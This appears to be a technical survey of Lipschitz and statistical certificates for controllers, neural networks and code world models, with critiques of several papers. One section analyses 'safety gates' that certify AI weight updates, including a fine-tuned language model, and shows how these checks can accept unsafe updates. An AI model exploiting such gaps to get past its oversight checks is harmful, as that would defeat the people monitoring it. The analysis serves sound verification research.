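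The number of samples grows exponentially with the size of one room's or vehicle's model, but not with the size of the network. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* extends the idea to Lyapunov functions and noisy measurements, for a network of 10,000 oscillators. It assumes that scaling a state scales the next state by the same factor. Samples on a sphere of radius 1 are then enough to prove stability for all states, including those close to the target, which many other Lyapunov certificates have to exclude. The paper claims full confidence only if the Lipschitz constant of the system is given.

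### Bounds from averages and from trajectories

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, propose a statistical bound on how badly a Lyapunov condition can fail for a robot arm. They measure the size of the violation at N random states, counting zero where the condition holds. They state as a proposition that, with high probability, the worst violation anywhere is at most the average violation in the sample plus a term that vanishes as N grows.

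The proposed bound cannot be right, because a small average does not rule out a large violation in a small region. Suppose the violation on [0, 1] is zero except for a triangular peak of height 1 and width 0.02. As samples accumulate, the average and the bound both approach 0.01, but the worst violation is still 1. The proof misuses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, by applying it to the difference between the sample average and the violation at individual points.

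If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, the average violation limits the worst violation, but only weakly. A violation of height s decreases with distance at a rate of at most L, so it contains a cone of height s and radius s/L. On a ten-dimensional domain of volume 1, with L = 1, an average violation of one millionth still allows a worst violation of about 0.3.

A related result in the paper adds L times a covering distance to the largest sampled value, which is the right approach. However, the paper's formula makes that distance shrink as L grows, even though L doesn't affect where the samples fall. None of this affects the measured results. On a simulated two-joint arm, tracking errors fell by 41% with ordinary friction, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute most of the improvement to the learned Lyapunov function.

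In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) aim for a weaker guarantee. They train a barrier on complete runs of the system from random starting states. With high confidence, the barrier's conditions then hold along a new run from the same distribution, except with a small probability that the method calculates. A few starting states could still be dangerous, but the method needs only realistic runs and no net over the state space. Rickard and colleagues note that methods based on pairs of consecutive states need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

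Even this method needs Lipschitz constants, because it records each run only at certain times. Let M_F bound the speed of the system and M_B the gradient of the barrier, and let K_F and K_B be Lipschitz constants of the velocity and of that gradient. Between two measurements a time τ apart, the barrier's rate of change can vary by at most

τ · M_F · (M_B · K_F + M_F · K_B).

The method tightens its condition by this amount, so more frequent measurements make the margin smaller.

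### Solvers and bound propagation

If the system's equations are known, a verifier can check whole regions of states instead of samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. On each simplex, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the barrier, its gradient and the system's motion. If these bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. Most splits occur where the barrier or its condition is close to zero, much as Mulagaleti and Del Prete's samples are densest near the boundary of the region.

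Vertovec and colleagues compared their program with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. For two barriers, each with two layers of 64 units, their program took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. For a barrier with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, their program took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The hardest test required about three million regions and 36 minutes.

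This approach does not depend on a slope estimate, and it can return a counterexample. But it needs either the system's equations or certified bounds on its behaviour. Where no formula is available, Vertovec and colleagues suggest deriving the bounds from a local Lipschitz constant, but that constant must also be obtained. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses the same task for barriers built from ReLU units.

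Lavaei (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, applies solvers to systems whose dynamics are partly or wholly unknown. The method uses a single recorded trajectory to build a representation of the system that a solver can use. It also relaxes the barrier condition to let h increase for up to k − 1 consecutive steps, by no more than a set amount at each step.

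## Certifying changes to a network's weights: the Lipschitz ball verifier

The certificates so far apply to a fixed network whose input varies, but one can also fix a set of tests and vary the weights. This is useful for a system that keeps learning after testing, because each update changes the network slightly and repeating all the tests may take too long. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) proposes a quick check for such updates, the Lipschitz ball verifier. It is an alternative to learned safety classifiers, which let some unsafe updates through in the paper's experiments.

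Let θ₀ be the vector of all the weights of a network that has passed its tests. In the main example, the network steers a robot past obstacles, and each test is a pair of start and target positions. The margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the tests. Suppose that changing the weights to θ shifts the robot's path by at most L · ‖θ − θ₀‖ in every test. The verifier accepts θ if

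‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot still hits nothing in any of the tests. This is the certified ball from the first section, with f(θ) as the smallest distance to an obstacle. One sample is enough, because the verifier rejects all weights outside the ball, including many safe ones. For a controller with 240 weights, the check takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for running the tests.

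### Why L must hold on the whole ball

A network usually has no global Lipschitz constant in its weights, because the effect of changing one layer grows with the weights of the next. Take a network with two weights whose output is w₁ · w₂, and suppose the output must stay below 2. At (1, 1) the output is 1, so the margin is 1. Dividing this margin by the slope there, √2, gives a candidate radius of about 0.71. But the weights (1.45, 1.45) are only 0.64 away, and their output is 2.10, which is over the limit.

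The remedy, as in the CLEVER score, is to use an L that holds throughout a ball of radius R and to cap the certified radius at R. In the example, the slope on that ball is at most √2 + R. Setting R = 0.517 gives L = 1.931 and m/L = 0.518, so every change shorter than 0.517 is safe. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds of this kind for classifiers, limiting how much one class's lead over another can change when a layer's weights change by a limited amount.

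### Estimated and provable constants

Scrivens generated 5,000 random controllers with 240 weights each and kept the one with the largest margin on 100 pairs of start and target positions. That margin was 0.326. To estimate L, Scrivens changed the weights in 300 ways, measured the effects, and multiplied the largest slope by 2.5. The result was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. All 200 random changes tested inside this ball were safe. In a further run, the verifier accepted all 500 proposed updates, and none was unsafe.

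Scrivens then repeated the construction for seven sizes of controller and also used the equations of motion to calculate a constant that the paper describes as provable. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the independent noise that the paper's recommended random steps add to each of the d weights. The typical length of a step is therefore σ√d, shown in the last column.

| Weights d | Estimated L | Provable L | Radius from estimate | Provable radius | Step scale σ | Step length |
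|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 | 0.00686 | 0.0629 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 | 0.00169 | 0.0262 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 | 0.00185 | 0.0513 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 | 0.0347 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 | 0.00070 | 0.0531 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 0.0562 | 0.00008 | 0.00056 | 0.0560 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 0.0237 |

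In every row, the step length matches the radius from the estimate. At the largest size, a typical step is more than 700 times longer than the provable radius, so a verifier that used the provable constant would reject almost every step. The paper claims an unconditional guarantee up to 17,408 weights, but that guarantee can apply only to the tiny balls in the fifth column. For steps to fit inside the smallest of these, σ would have to be about 0.0000002.

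Scrivens reports that σ falls with the number of weights, d, as d^(−0.54). The same fit to the provable radii gives about d^(−1.5), so doubling the number of weights divides the usable step scale by about 2.8 instead of 1.5.

The derivation of the provable constant also seems incomplete. It gives the slope at θ₀, which measures how the path responds to small weight changes around the original controller, but it does not show that the slope never exceeds that value elsewhere in the ball. This is the same error as in the example with two weights.

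The gap between the constants is much smaller for controllers without internal memory. For four such networks, with 130 to 4,610 weights, the estimates range from 31 to 64. The provable constant is 45.7 for all four, which is surprising because it is calculated from the weights.

### Random changes and the worst change

The estimates come mainly from random changes to the weights, which miss the steepest direction, as random pairs of images do. If an output depends roughly linearly on 17,408 weights, a random direction typically gives less than 1% of the steepest slope, and the largest of 200 random slopes reaches only about 2%. A safety factor of 2.5 is too small to make up the difference. Testing random changes inside the finished ball misses the steepest direction for the same reason.

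Experiments on other networks show how much the effect of a weight change depends on its direction. On every task in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), weight changes that followed the gradient did more damage than random changes of the same length. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise of scale 0.01 to the roughly 7.6 billion weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. With 99% confidence, its score on a safety benchmark stayed the same in more than 90% of directions, but a small change in the worst direction destroyed all the abilities they measured.

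Training steps are not random either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ten steps of training on harmful examples broke the model's safety behaviour. Scrivens lists the lack of any analysis of adversarial changes as one of the verifier's limitations.

### Ball chaining

A single ball limits how far a network can improve. Ball chaining extends the range in three steps:

1. Measure the margin at the current centre, estimate L there, and calculate the radius.
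2. Propose updates that improve performance, and accept those that stay inside the ball.
3. Make the best accepted network the new centre, run the tests again, and return to the first step.

The new tests are essential. After a move of length s, a valid L guarantees a margin of at least m − L · s, which certifies a ball of radius m/L − s that lies entirely inside the old one. The chain can extend beyond the old ball only if the tested margin exceeds this minimum or if L is smaller near the new centre.

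For the robot with 240 weights, ten balls improved performance by 10.4% on average and moved the weights 3.5 times the radius of the first ball. In the run Scrivens describes in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007, as better controllers steered closer to the obstacles.

In a simulation of a robot arm, "safe" meant that the reward stayed above a threshold, so improving the reward also tended to increase the margin. The margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61, and the weights moved an average of 17 times the first radius. When Scrivens added obstacles around the arm, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe controllers out of 400 in one of five runs. This cannot happen with a valid L on the tests that define the margin, so either the estimate of L was too low or the later tests included situations that the margin did not cover.

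Engineers have used similar methods to tune controllers since 2015, when SafeOpt introduced the idea of starting from safe settings and gradually expanding the set of settings known to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements at once. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe a version whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement noise. It allows a setting x if some earlier setting xᵢ, with measured performance yᵢ, satisfies

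yᵢ − E − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ h,

where h is the lowest safe performance. The allowed region is the union of all the balls so far, whereas ball chaining keeps only the latest.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies this version to the steering controller of a real test vehicle. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding an upper bound on L is "not trivial" in practice. Finding one is even harder for thousands of network weights, which have no individual physical meaning.

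### Fine-tuning a language model

Scrivens also tested chaining on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that Chen and colleagues studied. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 1.26 million. Scrivens estimated a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiplied it by 5. The constants added up to 90.59, so a margin of 1.0 gave a radius of 0.0110.

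The verifier accepted 158 of the 200 training steps without a test. The other 42 left the current ball, but each resulting model passed a safety test of ten adversarial prompts and became the centre of a new ball. In total, the weights moved 234 times the radius. Scrivens calls the set of prompts the oracle, and writes that the experiment "validates the compositional Lipschitz mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety oracle". Even the mechanism's guarantee depends on the estimated constants, and multiplying an estimate by 5 does not prove it is high enough.

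A second run used 50 prompts. The verifier accepted 151 steps without a test, and 20 of the 49 tested models failed. The final model was unsafe, with a score of 0.98. If the program undid every failed step, the final model must have been in the ball of a model that had passed, so the verifier accepted an unsafe change (unless the test gives inconsistent results). If the program did not undo failed steps, the check did not keep unsafe changes out of the model.

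The margin of 1.0 is also questionable. The score appears to be the share of prompts the model handles safely. If 0.98 counts as unsafe, a perfect score is at most 0.02 above the threshold, so the margin should be at most 0.02 and the radius at most 0.0002.

A score of this kind can also drop with little warning. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open models and tested them on 80 harmful requests. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain distance, and then their safety fell almost like a step function. Slopes measured on the flat part do not show how close the drop is.

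*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a smaller experiment on a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an older model. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice that of the fine-tuned model. The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All 50 changes inside the cap were safe, but 8 of the 100 outside it were not. If any of those eight changes was shorter than 97, the estimate of L was too low.

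### Valid constants for large models

Scrivens also derives a formula for each layer's constant in a language model, which gives 94 for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The derivation multiplies this constant by how much later layers can amplify a change, but the reported radii appear to omit that factor. If each later layer doubled a change, the factor for the first of 28 layers would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Scrivens calls calculating usable constants at this scale the key open problem.

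Adding random noise to the weights gives a valid constant without any analysis of the network. Suppose a safety score always lies between 0 and 1, and average it over Gaussian noise of scale σ in every weight. Chen and colleagues show that this average has Lipschitz constant

L = 1/(√(2π) · σ),

however sensitive the original network is. For Qwen2.5-7B with σ = 0.003, L is about 133. They establish statistically that the average safety score is at least 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.4/133, or 0.003, and a sharper formula in the same paper raises it to 0.0038. This is tiny compared with the noise itself, which has a typical length of about 260. The guarantee also applies only to a model that adds fresh noise to its weights, and only to its average score.

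### The tests are a second sample

Even with a valid L, the ball certifies behaviour only on the tests that defined the margin. The controller might hit an obstacle from an untested starting position, and the language model might give a harmful answer to a prompt outside the ten tested. Scrivens acknowledges this restriction, and argues that safety standards for aircraft and cars also define an operating domain and that classifiers are reliable only on data like their training data. However, the 100 pairs of positions are only a sample of the robot's operating domain.

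For the robot, a second Lipschitz constant would close the gap. Let L_s bound how much the path shifts when the start and target positions move, for every controller in the ball, and let ρ be the covering radius of the tested pairs. From any start to any target, the robot's distance to the obstacles is then at least

m − L · ‖θ − θ₀‖ − L_s · ρ.

This would take far more tests. L_s is at least 1, because moving the start moves the beginning of the path by the same amount, so ρ must be less than the margin of 0.326. The start and target together have four coordinates, each between −10 and 10. By the volume argument from the section on certified optimisation, covering all such pairs takes at least 2.9 million tests, even with no margin left for changes to the weights.

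Random tests take much less work but give a weaker guarantee. If 100 new random pairs all have a margin of at least m, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of all pairs do. The ball remains valid for those pairs if L also holds for them. The pairs must be new because Scrivens chose the controller for its performance on the original list.

A covering argument is unlikely to work for prompts, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. If a model passes ten random prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 74% of prompts from the same source. If it passes 50, the figure is 94%. Neither figure applies to prompts that an attacker chooses.

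Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, address both gaps without a Lipschitz constant. They give each weight an interval and use bound propagation to calculate the lowest accuracy on the test examples that any network within those intervals could have. To extend the result to new examples from the same source, they subtract an allowance for sampling error. With N random examples and confidence 1 − β, the allowance is

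√(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

or 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. The intervals must be fixed before anyone draws these examples, since otherwise the optimiser could fit the intervals to them.

The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so the early layers can hardly change. In an experiment with small colour photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained an entire 18-layer network on the first task, then updated only its last layer.

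## When the function jumps: world models written as code

The Lipschitz certificates described so far assume that a small change in the input or the weights causes a small change in the output. Computer programs often break this assumption, because an if-statement can apply different rules to two inputs that are almost equal. This matters for code world models, programs that a language model writes to predict how an environment responds to each action.

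In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) use such programs to play board and card games. They give a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. The model writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the state after each move and calculates the rewards. A search algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. This method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 10 games.

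To pass the acceptance test, the program must return the same next state, rewards and legal moves as the real game for every recorded move. The language model corrects the program until it passes or the budget runs out. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strong play requires a program with the right rules. However, the test covers only the recorded moves.

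An incorrect program can pass a test that never triggers its error. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a small chess-like game in which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides about half of the games between search algorithms but only 2.5% of random games, so a test on 40 random games has about a 36% chance of never triggering it. With draws counted as half a win, a player whose program lacked the rule won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had the full rules.

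### A cart and a missing wall

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, moves the problem to continuous systems. In the main example, a cart has position x and velocity v, and a controller pushes it with a force a between −1 and 1. Each time step of 0.1 seconds gives

v′ = 0.97v + 0.3a, x′ = x + 0.1v′.

If there is a wall at 8 and x′ is 8 or more, the cart stops and its next state is (8, 0). The cart earns a small reward on the far left and a larger one on the far right, beyond the wall. The program under test uses the same equations without the wall, so it is exactly right except when the cart hits the wall.

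The test consists of N independent runs, each with 80 random pushes. If a run hits the wall with probability r, all N runs miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N,

and the program passes. For example, 1,000 independent samples all miss a region of probability 0.001 about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. For the cart, r refers to whole runs, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

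Aguilar Martín defines the danger of the procedure as the expected cost of using whatever program it accepts. For a fixed program without the wall,

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N.

The play cost is the reward lost by planning with the wrong program, divided by the difference in reward between planning with the correct program and pushing at random. A cost of 1 means that, on average, the planner did no better than random pushes. If a language model writes the program, the cost can depend on the sample, so the product is exact only if cost and acceptance are uncorrelated.

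The planner simulates about 200 sequences of pushes over the next 40 steps, makes the first push of the best sequence, and plans again. The table shows the results of a 40-run test.

| Wall position | Chance that a run hits the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Play cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 1.03 | 0.65 |
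| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With the correct program, the planner went left and earned 17.77 on average. When the program left out the wall, the planner drove the cart into the wall in every run and kept pushing, because the program predicted that the cart would pass through. The planner earned 0.02 this way with the wall at 8. Random pushes averaged 0.53, mostly because of a few lucky runs, so a cost slightly above 1 does not mean the planner usually did worse than random.

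The formula for the miss probability also held in simulation. With the wall at 8, the program passed 66.7% of 300 tests, close to the 66.2% predicted from a separate estimate of r. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the program's error is exactly zero in any run that misses the wall. The same test does catch errors that are present everywhere. When Aguilar Martín doubled the drag in the program, the mistake showed up in every run.

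### Programs written by a language model

Aguilar Martín then asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the program from a description that left out the wall. With the wall at 8, half of the 40 independent samples contained no collision. All 20 programs written from those samples passed, but they lacked the wall and led the planner to push against it. When a sample contained a collision, the models added the exact rule.

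Across the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop, the models wrote the correct rule in 105 of the 111 attempts where the data revealed it. Two of the six incorrect rules covered only the collisions in the sample, and the test rejected them. The other four included the pendulum's correct stop but added a nonexistent one on the opposite side, where no sample contradicted it.

The models did much worse in two dimensions, where the obstacle was a sticky disc or square. None of 156 attempts recovered the region, even though the samples showed the vehicle getting stuck. The models often mistook the disc for the whole area on one side of a straight line. In one set of 20 samples, a simple least-squares fit recovered the circle every time and the language model never did. Better models may close this gap, but no model can infer a wall from the sample alone if the sample never touches it.

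### What the test certifies for Lipschitz functions

Let f map each state and action to the next state in the real environment, and let f̂ be the program's version. Suppose that both have Lipschitz constant L on a region U and that they differ by at most ε at every sample. If x is within ρ of a sample p, then

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(p)‖ + ‖f(p) − f̂(p)‖ + ‖f̂(p) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε + 2Lρ.

We still need to show that random samples leave no large gaps. We divide U into K cells so small that no two points in the same cell are more than ρ apart. Unlike Voronoi cells, these do not depend on where the samples fall. If every cell contains a sample, every point of U is within ρ of a sample.

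Let qᵢ be the probability that a sample lands in cell i. Then M independent samples all miss that cell with probability (1 − qᵢ)^M. The probability that at least one cell stays empty is at most the sum of these probabilities, so

P(every cell receives a sample) ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − qᵢ)^M.

With 100 cells of probability 0.01 each, the bound is about 34% for M = 500 and 99.6% for M = 1,000. The true probability for M = 500 is about 51%. The bound is lower because it counts a case with several empty cells once for each empty cell.

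Aguilar Martín applies this to the cart, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. Away from the wall, L is 0.97 + 0.3 = 1.27. Taking one step from each of 40 runs gives 40 independent samples, spread over a small region near the start. With eight equally likely cells, the chance that some cell contains no sample is at most 8 × (7/8)⁴⁰ = 3.8%. Nine cells raise this bound to 8.1%, so eight is the most that 95% confidence allows. The cells have ρ = 0.6, so with ε = 0.01 the program's error is at most 0.01 + 2 × 1.27 × 0.6 ≈ 1.53.

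Using all 80 steps of each run reduces the bound to 0.93. Since steps within a run are not independent, Aguilar Martín used 20,000 simulated runs to estimate how often a whole run misses each cell. This allowed 36 cells with ρ = 0.363. In a check at the wall, the program that left out the wall was wrong by 4.2. L would have to exceed 5.77 for an error that large to go unnoticed in the certified region.

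But the certified region includes only positions within about 0.53 of the origin, while the walls in the experiments are between 2 and 10. The region contained at most 1.9% of the states that the planner simulated with the wrong program, because that share fell in a box that contains the region and is almost seven times its size.

### Where the argument breaks

The wall is at 8 again, and the cart moves at v = 2 with a push of 0.2, so that v′ = 2. From x = 7.79, its next state is (7.99, 2). From x = 7.81, it would reach 8.01, so it hits the wall and its next state is (8, 0). The starting positions differ by 0.02 and the new velocities by 2, which gives a slope of 100. Starting from 7.7999 and 7.8001 gives a slope of 10,000, and closer pairs on either side of 7.8 give even larger slopes, so no finite L is large enough for all such pairs.

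The inequality ‖f(x) − f(p)‖ ≤ Lρ fails when x and p lie on opposite sides of the jump. The rest of the argument still holds. Every cell is as likely as before to receive a sample, and the program still has a Lipschitz constant of 1.27. But a cell can contain both 7.79 and 7.81. If its only sample is at 7.79, the prediction is exactly right there, but the predicted velocity at 7.81 is wrong by 2.

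If no run hits the wall, the samples don't reveal it, because every slope between them is at most 1.27, as it would be without the wall. We can derive the program's Lipschitz constant from its code, but finding the environment's constant requires knowledge of the environment, such as its physics.

If both functions had L = 1.27, an error of 4.2 could not be confined to a narrow region. The error could change by at most 2L per unit of distance, so it would stay above 0.01 for a distance of about 1.65. Aguilar Martín tested a smooth error by adding a patch of extra drag to the environment near position 4 and leaving it out of the program. About 18% of random runs revealed the omission, compared with 14% for a wall at 4, and the omission did not hurt the planner's performance.

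### Which learned functions are Lipschitz

Networks with ReLU or tanh activations are Lipschitz on all inputs, by the product bound on their weights. Luo and colleagues show that adding a layer's input to its output, as residual networks do, raises that layer's Lipschitz constant by at most 1. An if-statement does not always cause a jump. ReLU uses different rules for positive and negative inputs, but both give 0 when the input is 0. Its slope does jump there, so LipVor cannot certify ReLU networks as monotone.

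Dot-product self-attention, as the first section noted, is generally Lipschitz only on bounded inputs. The reason is that it takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on products of the inputs. Suppose that three positions hold the numbers −R, s and R, and that all the weight matrices equal 1. The output at the middle position is

(−R · e^(−sR) + s · e^(s²) + R · e^(sR)) / (e^(−sR) + e^(s²) + e^(sR)).

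At s = 0, the slope of this output with respect to s is (2R² + 1)/3. That is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every R. Luo and colleagues report one bound that grows roughly as δ²√n for n positions and inputs of norm at most δ.

A decision tree returns a fixed value in each region and jumps at the borders, so it is not Lipschitz unless it returns the same value everywhere. Thresholds also jump, as when a bank approves every applicant who scores at least 600. An argmax returns the option with the highest score, so it jumps when the top two scores cross.

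### Certificates for functions that jump

If the jumps are at known places, one can split the domain there and certify each piece using only its own samples. For a decision tree, one evaluation per region is enough, because the output is constant within each region. For the cart, one piece would contain all the states and pushes that lead to a collision. The environment always returns (8, 0) there, so its Lipschitz constant on that piece is zero. However, the split has to follow the jumps in both the environment and the program, and if the program omits a wall, reading its if-statements won't reveal the environment's jump there.

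Another option is to certify the score before the threshold, as the certificates for classifiers do. The decision then stays the same at every distance below the score's margin divided by its Lipschitz constant. For the cart, the score can be the clearance,

8 − x′ = 8 − x − 0.097v − 0.03a.

The clearance has a Lipschitz constant of 1.127 when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If the clearance is 0.5 for a given state and push, no state and push within 0.44 of them leads to a collision. The method can't certify inputs close to the threshold, and it requires knowing that the wall exists.

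Without such knowledge, one can still bound the probability of failure. If the program agrees with the environment in N fresh random runs, then with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees in at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/N of all such runs, by the bound for random samples in the section on barrier functions. For 40 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 7.5%.

The runs must be fresh because a program can fit the data used to write it. Of 650 programs that scored perfectly on their original sample, 40 failed a new sample of the same size. With the wall at 8, one sample of 40 runs has a 63% chance of missing the wall, and requiring a second lowers the chance of missing it to 40%.

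The limit also applies only to runs with random pushes. With the wall at 8, 1.1% of random runs hit it, well below the 7.5% limit, but every run with the planner did. A single test run with the planner would therefore have revealed the missing wall. Correcting the program changes what the planner does, so one would have to repeat this test after each correction.

Aguilar Martín also tried comparing predictions with outcomes during use and steering the planner away from places where a prediction had failed. For the cart and the pendulum, one collision was enough to mark the obstacle. With sticky discs, the method failed in 7 of 20 runs at the most distant setting.
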